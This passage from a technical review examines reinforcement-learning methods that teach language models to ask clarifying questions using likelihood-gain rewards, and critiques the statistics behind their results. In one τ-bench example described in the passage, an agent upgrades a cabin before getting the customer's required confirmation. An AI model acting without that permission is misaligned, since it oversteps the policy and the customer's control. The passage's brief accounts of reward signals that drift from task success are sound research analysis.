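The last row of the table is the most troubling for the reward. The original model does the scoring, and the improved conversations make the gold response much easier for it to predict. Yet when the same model answers from those conversations, it wins only 57% of the time after two rounds, barely distinguishable from chance with 300 comparisons, and 50% after three. Andukuri and colleagues attribute this to the original model never having learned to use the conversation.

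Teacher forcing may explain how both can be true. Zara's gold response opens by referring to her background as an astrophysicist, and once the text has begun that way, a conversation about her work makes the next words much more probable. When the original model writes its own response, it may instead start a generic numbered list, after which the personal details have little influence. The likelihood measures whether the conversation contains the information, which the model may not use in its own response.

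Judging by the win rates, STaR-GATE's success comes more from learning to answer from the conversation than from asking better questions. With the improved conversations, the win rate is 7 points above chance when the original model answers and 22 points above when the trained model answers. This split is only approximate, because the two skills may depend on each other. Andukuri and colleagues don't report how well the trained model answers from the original model's conversations, which would show how much the answer training achieves without better questions.

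In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) found a similar gap on a different kind of task. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to imitate dialogues about financial reports, without a likelihood reward. The models almost never asked about ambiguous questions before training, but asked about 68% and 71% of them afterwards. Even when a model was right to ask, its final answer was correct only 28% of the time for Llama and 18% for Qwen.

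Su and Healey conclude that the main difficulty is answering after the clarification. Their figures somewhat exaggerate this difficulty, because they count a model as right to ask even when it asked about the wrong thing. The simulated user then replied only that the question was irrelevant, so some of the wrong answers resulted from bad questions. Whether the fault lies in the question or the answer, learning to ask doesn't guarantee that a model will be helpful.

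### Learning from the worst conversation as well

STaR-GATE discards nine conversations out of ten, so the model never learns what a bad one looks like. *TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2026; first released in June 2025) keeps the worst conversation along with the best. "TO" stands for trajectory optimization, where a trajectory is the full sequence of questions in a conversation.

A round starts the same way, with ten conversations for each pair and the original model scoring the gold response after each. The current questioner then writes one answer from the best conversation and another from the worst. The model first learns to imitate the best questions and the answer that followed them, much as in STaR-GATE. Then it trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one.

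Let q_w be the questions in the best conversation and q_l those in the worst. Write π for the model in training and π_ref for a fixed copy of it from the end of the imitation stage. The loss for the questions, which training tries to make small, is

$$L_{\text{questions}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(q_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(q_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q_l \mid x)}\right),$$

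where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the model responds to the comparison. At the start the model equals its copy, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. It falls as the model comes to favour the best questions over the worst ones more than the copy did.

The loss for the answers has the same form. Dou and Liu add the two losses, with a weight of one third on the questions and two thirds on the answers. Changing the weights made little difference, as win rates after one round stayed between 76 and 79% for answer weights from one half to six sevenths.

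This does penalise bad conversations, but it uses the likelihood only to rank them. A pair whose log-likelihoods for the gold response differ by half a nat counts as much as a pair that differs by fifty, so if all ten conversations were about equally good, the model still learns to avoid one of them for no good reason. The method also labels the answer from the best conversation as preferred because of the conversation it came from, without checking that the answer itself is better. And since each conversation is still judged as a whole, a good question in a losing conversation becomes less likely along with the bad ones.

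Dou and Liu use the same two measures as STaR-GATE, the log-probability of the gold response and a win rate judged by GPT-4. They had GPT-4 judge every pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results, whereas STaR-GATE randomised the order. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won against the original.

| Questioner | Method | Trained model's answer first | Trained model's answer second | Average |
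|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | STaR-GATE | 82 | 66 | 74 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO without the imitation stage | 74 | 49 | 61 |
| Mistral 7B | TO-GATE | 90 | 76 | 83 |
| Gemma 7B | STaR-GATE | 86 | 69 | 78 |
| Gemma 7B | DPO without the imitation stage | 67 | 46 | 57 |
| Gemma 7B | TO-GATE | 86 | 77 | 82 |

GPT-4 clearly favoured whichever answer came first. Swapping the order moved the win rate by 9 to 25 points, at least as much as most of the differences between methods, so judging in both orders was worthwhile. The rerun of STaR-GATE on Mistral scored 74%, close to the original 72%, which is some evidence that the earlier result was sound.

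TO-GATE beat STaR-GATE by 9.3 points on Mistral, the improvement that Dou and Liu highlight. On Gemma the difference was only 3.7 points, which could easily be chance with a test set of this size. Training only on pairs of good and bad conversations did worse than imitation alone on both models, which Dou and Liu attribute to noise in the automatically generated pairs. Training on pairs seems to help a model that can already ask reasonable questions, but to be a poor way of teaching a model to ask them.

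They also removed the pairwise training for questions and for answers separately. The win rate on Mistral dropped from 83.2% to 77.5% without it for questions, but only to 81.0% without it for answers. This seems to be the opposite of what Andukuri and colleagues found, but the imitation stage presumably still taught the model to answer from the conversation. The comparison only shows that, after that stage, there was more left to gain from training the questions than the answers.

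In TO-GATE, as in STaR-GATE, the likelihood of the gold response became an unreliable guide to answer quality during training. TO-GATE's log-probability for the gold response rose through the third round and fell in the fourth, but from the second round onward answer quality no longer followed it reliably. STaR-GATE's win rate peaked after the second of its three rounds while the likelihood was still rising, so using the likelihood to decide when to stop would have selected a model with a lower win rate.

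## Using the user's hidden goal as the target

STaR-GATE trained one model both to ask and to answer, which made it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the questions. Deng and colleagues train a model that only asks, while a separate agent whose weights never change does the task. Any real change in the agent's success therefore comes from the questions and the replies to them. The target text in their training is the user's hidden goal instead of a gold response.

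### A questioner that watches an agent

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents at a simulated customer-service desk. The agent gets a policy document and tools that read or change the database of a shop or an airline, and it talks to a simulated customer. The customer's instructions, which the agent can't see, state who the customer is and what they want. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires.

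Each set of instructions allows only one correct final database. To check this, Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and looked for ambiguities in the tasks that rarely succeeded. Having one correct outcome suits a likelihood reward because a single text can state that outcome in full, though real customers are seldom so definite about what they want.

Deng and colleagues add a questioner, a version of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters. After each of the agent's tool calls, the questioner reads the dialogue and the tool's output, then either declines to ask or writes one question. Its prompt tells it to ask about the customer's intent and to leave alone anything the tools could find. The customer's reply joins the dialogue and the agent carries on. (The agent can also ask the customer things itself, so even the runs without a questioner contain some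 questions.)

### Rewriting the goal

The benchmark's instructions make a poor target text as they stand. They address the customer as "you" and list product details in a computer format full of brackets and colons. They also include personality traits for the simulated customer to act out, such as "messy, creative, outgoing, rigid, cautious" for a customer named Mei Martin, and a questioner shouldn't be rewarded for discovering these traits.

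The original format of the goals can distract a small model, so Deng and colleagues use a language model to rewrite each goal as plain text in the first person. It removes the personality traits, turns the lists of details into phrases, and keeps specific values such as addresses and order numbers. Mei Martin's goal now begins "My name is Mei Martin and my zip code is 32124" and then describes the light bulb she wants to exchange and the one she wants instead.

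The rewriting can garble a goal. Mei Martin also has an office chair with no armrests, and her instructions don't specify a replacement for it. The rewritten goal has her exchanging a chair with "black color, and high-back to none". An error like this probably does little harm by itself, since every question in a group is scored against the same text, but it adds noise to the reward.

The rewriting preserves values such as order numbers, which are part of the goal, so a reply that contains one will tend to raise the goal's probability. A question that asks for an order number can therefore earn reward even if the agent could have looked the number up. Only the questioner's prompt discourages such questions.

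### Training and the choice not to ask

To collect training data, Deng and colleagues recorded 500 dialogues from retail training tasks, with a larger model asking the questions. From the first 16 agent steps of each dialogue, they extracted 2,676 decision points in total, each with the history so far and the rewritten goal. The small questioner writes its own questions at each decision point and learns from their rewards, rather than imitating the larger model's questions.

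The training algorithm is DAPO, short for Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization, which researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong developed for mathematics problems and described in *DAPO* (2025). One update for the questioner works as follows:

1. The program picks 16 decision points, and the questioner produces eight outputs at each, which may be questions or refusals to ask.
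2. A simulated user answers each question. It is stricter about vague questions than the one used for testing.
3. The questioner's own current weights supply the likelihood gain for each output.
4. The program converts the eight gains into group-relative advantages and applies each advantage to every token of its output.
5. It adjusts the weights, going over the same batch four times.

The "decoupled clip" limits how much step 5 can change any one token's probability. Once that probability has risen by 28% or fallen by 20% since sampling, the program stops encouraging further movement in that direction. Earlier algorithms usually used 20% both ways, which lets a token with a probability of 0.01 rise only to 0.012. The higher upper limit gives unusual wordings more of a chance to become common. The clipping applies to the update and doesn't change the reward.

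"Dynamic sampling" means discarding groups in which every output earned the same reward. With mathematics problems, rewards tie when all the answers are right or all are wrong. When the reward is a continuous gain in likelihood, an exact tie is unlikely unless none of the eight outputs contains a question.

Declining to ask scores zero because it leaves the dialogue unchanged, and the questioner learns when to ask from how that zero compares with the group's mean reward. In the sneaker example, the redundant confirmation scored −0.05 and the payment question 0.65. Suppose that in a group of eight outputs, three decline and five ask for the redundant confirmation. The mean reward is −0.03, so declining has a positive advantage and becomes more likely. If one of the five asks about payment instead, the mean rises to 0.06, so declining has a negative advantage and becomes less likely.

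This reward doesn't account for the user's time. A question that raises the goal's probability even slightly scores higher than asking nothing, and a pointless question scores lower only because its extra text happens to make the goal slightly harder to predict. Li, Wu and Meng penalise questions about clear queries, and another option is to subtract a small fixed penalty for every question. Deng and colleagues write that a practical system needs to weigh the information against the burden on the user, but they leave this to the agent or a separate controller.

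During training, the average reward rose from near zero to about 0.15 nats per token by the 200th update and kept rising. The goal's probability rose when the exchange was included and fluctuated with no clear trend when it wasn't. So the questioner was mostly getting more informative replies, rather than guessing goals better from the dialogue alone.

### Fewer questions and a few more successes

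The main experiment used Qwen3-8B as both the agent and the simulated customer. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs, and the number of questions per task. The average column weights the two domains equally.

| Questioner | Retail | Airline | Average | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5 | 13.3 | 14.9 | 4.2 |
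| Trained on a judge's scores | 18.3 | 8.0 | 13.2 | 2.9 |
| Trained on the goal's likelihood, without the baseline | 15.6 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 2.4 |
| Trained on the likelihood gain | 18.3 | 17.3 | 17.8 | 1.3 |
| None, customer states the full goal at the start | 20.0 | 16.0 | 18.0 | 0 |

Training on the gain had its clearest effect on the number of questions. The untrained questioner interrupted about four times per task, and the agent did no better than it did without a questioner. After training, the questioner asked less than a third as often, and it was the only one of the four in the table whose average was higher than the average with no questioner.

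The improvement in success is much less certain. It is 1.8 percentage points on retail, or about two of 115 tasks, and 3 points on airline, or one and a half of 50 tasks. If every attempt were independent, three runs over all 165 tasks would leave a standard error of about 2.6 points on the difference between the two averages, which is more than the 2.4-point improvement. That standard error covers only random variation in testing, and training also varies randomly.

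Training other questioners the same way gave similar results, which makes the result more convincing. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 14.8 to 17.2% after training, and Qwen3-4B from 15.7 to 19.4%. Deng and colleagues also prompted larger models to ask questions without training them. These scored between 11.9% and 18.1%, and the best was DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters. The trained 1.7-billion-parameter questioner came within 0.3 points of it while asking a third as many questions (1.3 against 3.9). That gap is far too small to rank them, but matching such a large model with so few questions is a good result for a training run that took 7 to 12 hours on four GPUs.

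### How little room there was

In the last row of the table, the customer explained everything in the first message, and the agent still completed only 18% of tasks. If the agent lost 2.6 points because it lacked information about the goal, even a perfect questioner couldn't have improved its results much. The other failures came from what the agent did with the information.

On airline tasks, the questioner scored higher than the full explanation, 17.3% to 16%. Deng and colleagues suggest that an agent handles details better when they arrive one at a time than in one long message. That's plausible, but the difference amounts to less than one task.

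The agent was weak for this benchmark. Yao and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline ones, and they left out models with 7 and 13 billion parameters because the tasks were too hard for them. Small models have since improved. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B, before any further training, scored 63.8% on an updated version of the airline tasks with GPT-4.1 as the customer. The versions differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the 18% ceiling is clearly specific to this agent and simulated customer.

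An agent can also pass some airline tasks by accident, because they require it to refuse a request and leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Qwen3-8B passes 14.3% of the airline tasks, which is much worse than doing nothing. A question could therefore raise the airline score by distracting the agent from a wrong booking, without clarifying anything, so the larger airline gains may not come entirely from clarification.

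### The run without the baseline

The hardest result to explain is that the agent's success fell to 12.8% with the version trained without the baseline. Deng and colleagues conclude that likelihood alone doesn't encourage informative questions. But the baseline cancels within each group, because all the group's outputs start from the same decision point. Training with either reward should therefore have produced almost the same questioner, unless the two rewards scored declining to ask differently.

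If the program had still scored declining as zero, which is higher than any log-probability, the questioner would soon have learned to stop asking questions. It asked 2.4 per task, nearly twice as many as the version trained on the gain, so that mistake looks unlikely. A score that was too low would fit better, because it would have taught the questioner to ask too readily. The program may have produced such a score by inserting the refusal into the context as though it were a question. But Deng and colleagues don't say how this run scored declining, so the gap remains unexplained.

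The 5-point gap between the two versions could also be luck. It is about twice the standard error from testing alone. The three runs behind each figure appear to be repeated tests of one trained model, and training twice with the same reward can produce two rather different questioners. If that's what happened, luck in training can shift the average by twice the questioner's whole benefit. Whatever the cause, the result is poor evidence that the subtraction matters for choosing between questions.

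### Other agents and a second team

The most convincing evidence comes from pairing the same trained questioner with other agents. The table gives average success over the two domains.

| Agent | No questioner | Prompted Qwen3-8B as questioner | Trained questioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.4 | 11.9 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7 | 15.9 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3 | 39.6 | 39.7 |
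| GLM-4-32B | 15.0 | 13.5 | 16.5 |
| Mean | 23.6 | 23.0 | 27.0 |

Deng and colleagues give the last mean as 27.3%, a rise of 3.7 points, but their rows average 27.0%, a rise of 3.4 points. The trained questioner helped all five agents in both domains. Three of the five retail gains are only one task each, and the ten comparisons aren't independent because they share one questioner and one set of tasks. Still, improvement in all ten would be surprising if the questions had no effect.

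Most of the rise came from airline tasks, where the mean improvement was 5.4 points, compared with 1.4 on retail. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved the most, from 30% to 42% on airline. The same agent reached 40% with the prompted questioner, so training added only about 2 points, or about one task. Training also reduced the number of questions from 2.7 per task to 0.7.

A second team, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reimplemented the questioner in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, again using Qwen3-8B as the agent. Average success rose from 17.4 to 22.9%, a bigger improvement than the original one. But Ask-before-Plan, a 2024 method that predicts whether a request needs clarifying before the agent plans, reached 23.6% in the same comparison. On τ³-bench, a newer version of the benchmark, the reimplemented questioner scored 24.3% and Ask-before-Plan 26.2%, against 17.0% for the agent alone.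 The benefit of asking therefore seems to replicate, but an older method that doesn't use the likelihood gain did at least as well.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also built their own system, which provides a better test of the reward. At each step the system acts, asks the customer a question, or sends a query to a verifier that can consult the database and the policy. One small model writes both the questions and the queries. It trains on the likelihood gain, and the reward for not asking is still zero. The target is the hidden goal for questions to the customer and the next correct tool call for queries to the verifier. With everything else fixed, replacing the untrained model with the trained one raised average success from 22.5% to 28.2%. This is a larger effect than Deng and colleagues measured, though some of it may come from the queries to the verifier.

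The second kind of query matters because customers know only a little of what the agent needs to find out. Li, Zhang and colleagues sorted 19,022 moments of uncertainty in recorded τ-bench dialogues, using GPT-5.5 for a first pass and correcting its labels by hand. Only 10.9% concerned the customer's intent or preferences. In the other 89.1%, the agent could have found the answer in the database, the policy or the earlier conversation, or by redoing a calculation. This is consistent with Qwen3-8B benefiting only slightly when it was given the full goal at the start.

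### How many questions to allow

Deng and colleagues also varied the limit on questions per task, under what they call forced sampling. Average success rose from about 15% with no questions to more than 21% at intermediate limits, then levelled off or fell, most noticeably on airline tasks. A limit of two shortened the dialogues from 24.2 steps to 22.1 but didn't improve success. Dialogues grew to 26.5 steps at a limit of six, then shrank to 23.6 at a limit of 16, probably because the replies spared the agent some useless tool calls. Higher limits added steps without adding successes.

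The peak of 21% is higher than the 18% the agent reached when given the full goal, so 18% isn't a firm upper limit. It's also higher than the 17.8% the trained questioner reached when it was free to decline and asked 1.3 questions per task. If forced sampling means the questioner had to ask whenever the limit allowed, it may have learned to decline too often. Its reward compares the probability of the goal after each question with the probability after silence, and a question could help the agent in ways this probability doesn't reflect, such as by making it recheck an order before changing it. The differences are again only a few tasks, so this explanation is tentative.

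Li, Zhang and colleagues found a similar curve when they limited how often their system could check whether it needed more information. Its success rate was 18.4% with one check per task, 29.4% with 16 and 28.2% with no limit. Both teams suspect that too many exchanges fill the agent's context with distracting material.

### Questions that come too late

Deng and colleagues describe two dialogues in detail. In the first, a customer says that travel insurance is already on a reservation but isn't showing. The questioner asks whether the reservation has insurance, and the agent checks and finds that it doesn't. The policy forbids adding insurance after booking, so the agent leaves the reservation unchanged and passes the case to a human. The question focused the agent on the right issue, but since the correct outcome was to change nothing, an agent that did nothing might have passed this task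 too.

In the second dialogue, a customer asks for a cabin upgrade for up to $600, without saying whether the limit covers the upgrade alone or the whole trip. The agent looks up the reservation and carries out the upgrade before the questioner asks about the budget. The reply clarifies the limit and the cost turns out to be acceptable, so the final outcome looks correct. But the agent has already broken the policy, which requires the customer's explicit confirmation before a change. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can pass an agent that made the right change without permission.

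The design makes this kind of failure likely, because the questioner can ask only after a tool call. That works well when the call was a search that returned several options, or an attempt that failed because a detail was missing. But asking is too late when the call has already changed something. For example, in the retail tasks the agent can exchange items from a delivered order only once, so a reply that arrives after a wrong exchange can't fix it.

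The reward also doesn't teach the questioner to ask sooner. A question about the budget raises the likelihood of the customer's goal whether or not the agent has already bought the upgrade, so a late question can earn as much as a timely one. Training the agent together with the questioner, which Deng and colleagues propose as future work, might help if the reward also included the outcome of the task. Li, Zhang and colleagues instead have their system decide before each action whether to ask. A question replaces the action at that step, so the agent has the reply before it accesses the database.

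## Using a short gold answer as the target

Training on a hidden goal or a gold response requires someone to write one for every request, but question-answering datasets already contain a usable target, the correct answer to each question. Li, Wu and Meng use these gold answers in CIGAsk, a training method named after counterfactual information gain, their term for the likelihood gain. As in STaR-GATE, one model both asks and answers. A program can check its final answer, so training needs no judge.

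A gold answer such as "73,260" also has no distinctive style or personal details, so any gain in likelihood has to come from the scoring model predicting the right figure.

### One dialogue and three rewards

The model receives a document and a query. It can think privately, ask the user a question, or give its final answer, and it can ask up to three questions per dialogue. GPT-4o plays the user and knows what the query was supposed to mean. Three rewards apply to each dialogue:

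- **Answer overlap** is the F1 score between the model's final answer and the gold answer, from 0 to 1. When the answer is a single number, this amounts to right or wrong.
- **The likelihood gain** of the gold answer scores each question, using a frozen scorer and a baseline that leaves out only the reply. The program clips the gain to between −0.5 and 2.0 nats and gives it a weight of 0.3.
- **The ambiguity bonus** adds 0.3 if the model asked about a query that the dataset labels ambiguous, and subtracts 0.3 if it asked about one labelled clear.

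A badly formatted question also costs 0.3.

Most of the experiments use the dataset from *PACIFIC* (Deng, Lei and colleagues, 2022), which contains questions about tables and text in financial reports. One annotator made a question ambiguous by leaving out one of the things it referred to, such as the type of loan, and a second wrote a clarifying question about it. An ambiguous question therefore lacks a single detail, which one good clarifying question should be enough to recover. The labels aren't fully reliable, since the two people who checked the dialogues had an agreement score of only 0.62, where 1 is perfect. More than a third of the questions require arithmetic.

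The main model is Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. It is first trained to imitate about 1,300 example dialogues. After this stage alone, the model never asked any questions. Reinforcement learning then runs for up to 300 updates, with five rollouts per query. This takes about 22 hours on eight GPUs.

### A table with two years in it

In one PACIFIC example, a table lists the parts of a company's deferred tax assets for 2018 and 2019. The user asks for the operating loss carryforward without giving a year, but means the figure at the end of 2019.

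A model that was only prompted to clarify asks, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user replies that the question is about the operating loss carryforward, information the model already had, and the model answers 131,028, an incorrect total. The trained model asks, "Which period are you asking about?" The user says December 31, 2019, and the model answers 73,260, which is correct.

Suppose the scorer assigns 73,260 a probability of 0.45 without a reply, because the 2018 figure is about as likely. A reply with the date raises this to 0.90, a log-probability gain of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The reply to the vague question leaves it at 0.45, so the gain is zero. F1 is 1 for the good dialogue and 0 for the other. Both dialogues receive the ambiguity bonus, which depends only on whether the model asked a question.

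Here F1 alone would have distinguished the two questions. The gain matters more when the final answer doesn't reflect the quality of the question. If the model had asked for more context and then guessed the right year, F1 and the bonus would have added up to 1.3, the same as for the good question, but the gain would still have been zero. If a model asks about the period and then misreads the table, its F1 is 0, but the gain from its question is still 0.69 nats.

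The upper limit of 2.0 nats wouldn't matter in this example. It affects only answers whose probability starts below about 0.14, since an answer that starts higher can gain less than 2 nats.

Clarifying questions are harder to score this way when the answer requires arithmetic. One PACIFIC query has the answer 5,072.5, the average of two figures in the table. A reply that identifies the two figures removes the ambiguity completely. But if the scorer has to predict "5,072.5" without first doing the calculation, it may still give the number a low probability, and the useful question may receive very little reward.

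### Why the gain can't teach when to ask

A dialogue without a question has no reply, so there is no gain to measure. The customer-service questioner received a reward of zero when it asked nothing, which training could compare with the gains from asking. CIGAsk instead uses two separate streams of reward.

The first stream holds the gains, credited to the turns in which the model asked a question. The second holds F1 plus the ambiguity bonus, both given at the end of the dialogue. The program normalises each stream separately by computing its group-relative advantages. A rollout that answers immediately contributes nothing to the first stream, so the gain can make one question more likely than another but can't make asking more likely than answering.

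F1 could in principle train the model to ask about ambiguous queries, because asking should lead to better answers. But a model that rarely asks has few chances to learn this, so the bonus directly rewards asking.

All the rollouts in a group share one query and one label, so every rollout that asks gets the same bonus or penalty. If all five ask, the bonus cancels when the program subtracts the mean, and only the quality of the questions and answers matters. The bonus therefore matters less for ambiguous queries as the model learns to ask about them.

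The bonus and F1 are part of the same reward stream, so their relative sizes matter. If the model asks an unnecessary question before correctly answering a clear query, it still receives 0.7, far more than it would for an immediate wrong answer.

### What normalisation does to the weight

The gain's weight of 0.3 has no effect if the program applies it before normalising the gain, because normalising cancels constant multipliers. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that when each reward is normalised separately, multiplying any of them by a positive constant doesn't change which outputs training favours.

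Suppose three rollouts ask about the operating loss, and their gains are 0.69, 0 and 0 nats. Their advantages are 1.15, −0.58 and −0.58. A weight of 0.3 reduces the gains to 0.21, 0 and 0 but leaves the advantages unchanged. To affect the advantages, the weight has to be applied after normalising, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) do in *GDPO*, a method for training on several rewards at once. The advantages then shrink to 0.35, −0.17 and −0.17.

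Normalising also magnifies small differences. Two questions with gains of 0.01 and 0.02 nats get advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, the same as two questions with gains of 0 and 2.0.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how much damage this can do. Agents in a text-based household simulation earned a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed at the task, that reward supplied much of the remaining variation, and dividing by the spread turned it into a strong training signal. The agents became excellent at predicting their surroundings but almost stopped completing tasks. Success ended at 1% or lower whether the extra reward had a weight of 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. Without the division, success matched that of agents trained without the extra reward.

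Leaving it out doesn't always help, since Liu and colleagues found no benefit when they trained a model to call tools. CIGAsk also didn't collapse the way Wang's agents did, but its gain stream can still make noise look like a real difference between questions. Setting very small gains to zero first, as Liang and colleagues do for search agents, would reduce this problem.

A group in which only one rollout asks has the opposite problem. That rollout's gain is also the mean of the stream, so its advantage is zero however good the question was. This would happen often in a model that seldom asks. If a model had an 8.7% chance of asking about each ambiguous query, the average rate Li and colleagues measured after training on F1 alone, about 30% of groups of five would contain exactly one question and only 6% would contain two or more. At the 87.3% rate of the full method, nearly every group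 would contain at least two. The bonus therefore teaches the model when to ask and also produces enough questions within a group for their gains to be compared.

Counting silent rollouts as zeros would give the single question a score, but one that depends only on the sign of its gain. The question's advantage would be 1.79 for any positive gain, whether 0.01 or 2.0 nats, and −1.79 for any negative one.

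### Results and the effect of each reward

The 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 0.795 on PACIFIC's validation set. Li and colleagues then retrained it with the same settings on two other datasets. On AbgCoQA, a set of conversations about text passages, it reached an F1 of 0.724. On AmbigNQ, a set of ambiguous general-knowledge questions, 51.1% of its answers matched a reference exactly.

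The AmbigNQ score is surprisingly high. The PACIFIC-trained model had an F1 of only 0.259 on general-knowledge questions from NQ Open, which draws on the same original collection as AmbigNQ. Learning to ask clarifying questions is unlikely to double what a model knows, so the two tests probably differ in some other way, perhaps in how many answers they accept.

The next table shows the results on PACIFIC when Li and colleagues removed the gain, the bonus or both. Every version kept the reward for F1.

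| Added rewards | F1, all queries | F1 after a question | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain and bonus | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Bonus only | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Gain only | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The bonus clearly controls how often the model asks clarifying questions. With the gain alone as the reward, the model asked them for only 17.1% of ambiguous queries, as expected, since the gain doesn't measure whether asking is better than not asking.

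The bonus seems to improve the questions too. Without it, the share of questions that failed roughly doubled. In most of these failures, the model either answered its own question before the user could reply or restated the query instead of asking anything.

Adding the gain to the bonus improved the answers that followed a question, but it also made the model ask about clear queries more often. About 16% of PACIFIC's validation queries are ambiguous, so at these rates roughly 60% of the full model's questions were about queries labelled clear. Some of those questions may have been reasonable, since the checkers did not fully agree.

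It's less certain that better questions explain the rise in overall F1. The gain-only model asked clarifying questions on roughly 6% of queries, yet its overall F1 was 5.3 points higher than that of the model trained with neither reward. Even if those queries would otherwise have scored zero, their average F1 of 0.733 would add only about 4 points. Most of the improvement probably came from queries the model answered directly, which the gain doesn't reward. Training on better questions may have improved its answers in general, or one run may have gone better than the other by chance.

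The differences Li and colleagues found when they varied the bonus look like luck. F1 was 0.736 with no bonus, 0.702 with a bonus of 0.1, 0.795 with 0.3, and 0.703 with 0.5. It's hard to see why a small bonus would hurt, a medium one help a lot, and a larger one hurt again. Each figure comes from a single run with the same random seed, and random variation of several points between runs would easily explain the pattern. They also chose 0.3 because it did best on the validation set, and they report their main result on that same set, so 0.795 is probably slightly too high.

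The 3-billion-parameter model's collapse without the gain is harder to interpret. The two runs shared starting weights, seed and bonus, but an F1 of nearly zero after a question is much worse than bad questions alone should produce. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) made an untrained 9-billion-parameter model answer PACIFIC's ambiguous queries without asking, and its F1 was still 0.52. A smaller model would do worse, but it should still be able to guess after a useless question.

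The 3-billion-parameter model had probably stopped giving usable answers after its questions. The gain may have prevented this, which is valuable, but we can't tell from the comparison how much it improved the questions themselves.

One risk is that any properly formatted question about an ambiguous query earns the bonus. Liu and colleagues recommend giving an easy reward only when a harder one passes a threshold. CIGAsk could do this by giving the bonus only when the user's reply made the gold answer more probable.

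### Comparisons with earlier methods

Li and colleagues also trained CIGAsk on the base models that two earlier methods had used, without adjusting any settings. They compared the results on PACIFIC with the scores reported for those methods.

| Base model | Method | F1 | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | CIGAsk | 0.774 | 81.3% | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Berant and colleagues | 0.726 | 42.9% | 20.6% |
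| Zephyr 7B | CIGAsk | 0.709 | 71.2% | 4.4% |
| Zephyr 7B | ACT | 0.681 | | |

CIGAsk's lead on Gemma comes from a difference in the test data. Berant and colleagues tested on 640 queries, half of them ambiguous. Their model had an F1 of 0.657 on the ambiguous half and 0.795 on the clear half, which averages 0.726. In CIGAsk's test, only 16% of the queries are ambiguous. With that mix, Berant and colleagues' model would average 0.773, so the methods are level.

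The asking rates aren't comparable either. Berant and colleagues state the penalty for each question in the model's prompt and train it to maximise F1 minus that penalty and another for long answers. Their figures average over penalties of 0, 2 and 20 F1 points per question. At 20 points, seldom asking is usually the right choice. Their model can also list several possible answers instead of asking, which CIGAsk can't do.

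*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces the other method, ACT. It trains on pairs of replies, one asking a question and the other answering, with the appropriate one marked as preferred. The score of 0.681 compares the model's next turn with the next turn in the dataset, so it partly measures how closely a clarifying question matches the annotator's wording. When Chen and colleagues let the dialogues continue and scored their outcomes, F1 was 0.657.

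That is a fairer figure to compare with CIGAsk's 0.709, and it makes CIGAsk's lead bigger. But Chen and colleagues designed ACT for situations with little data and trained it on only 250 conversations, while CIGAsk's imitation stage alone used about 1,300. The extra data could explain much of CIGAsk's lead.

In the two extra runs, Gemma and Zephyr were trained with CIGAsk the same way but asked clarifying questions on only 3 to 4% of clear queries, compared with Qwen's 26%. The reward evidently doesn't always produce so many unnecessary questions, though one run per model isn't enough to tell whether the difference came from the base model or from chance.

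### Unfamiliar questions and missing labels

Training a model to clarify could make it ask about everything or damage its ability to answer ordinary questions. Li and colleagues checked for both using 500 questions each from TriviaQA and NQ Open, which the model hadn't trained on. When it had to answer directly, its F1 was 56.2% on TriviaQA and 25.9% on NQ Open, slightly above the base model's 54.0% and 25.1%. When it was free to ask, it asked about 5.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 9.4% of the NQ Open questions.

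Some of those questions were sensible. Given "who won oscar for best director this month", the model asked which year the user meant. Others added little, such as one that began "Do you mean" and then asked which gangster was due for release from Alcatraz in November 1939. The F1 scores come from direct answers, so they don't show whether asking helped. On NQ Open, more than 9.4% of questions may have deserved clarification, since AmbigNQ's ambiguous questions come from the same original collection, so a low rate isn't necessarily a success.

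Li and colleagues' models all have 3 to 9 billion parameters, so it's unclear how much a larger model would benefit. A more practical obstacle is that the bonus needs an ambiguity label for every training query, and ordinary requests don't have one. Li and colleagues suggest estimating the label from how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning.

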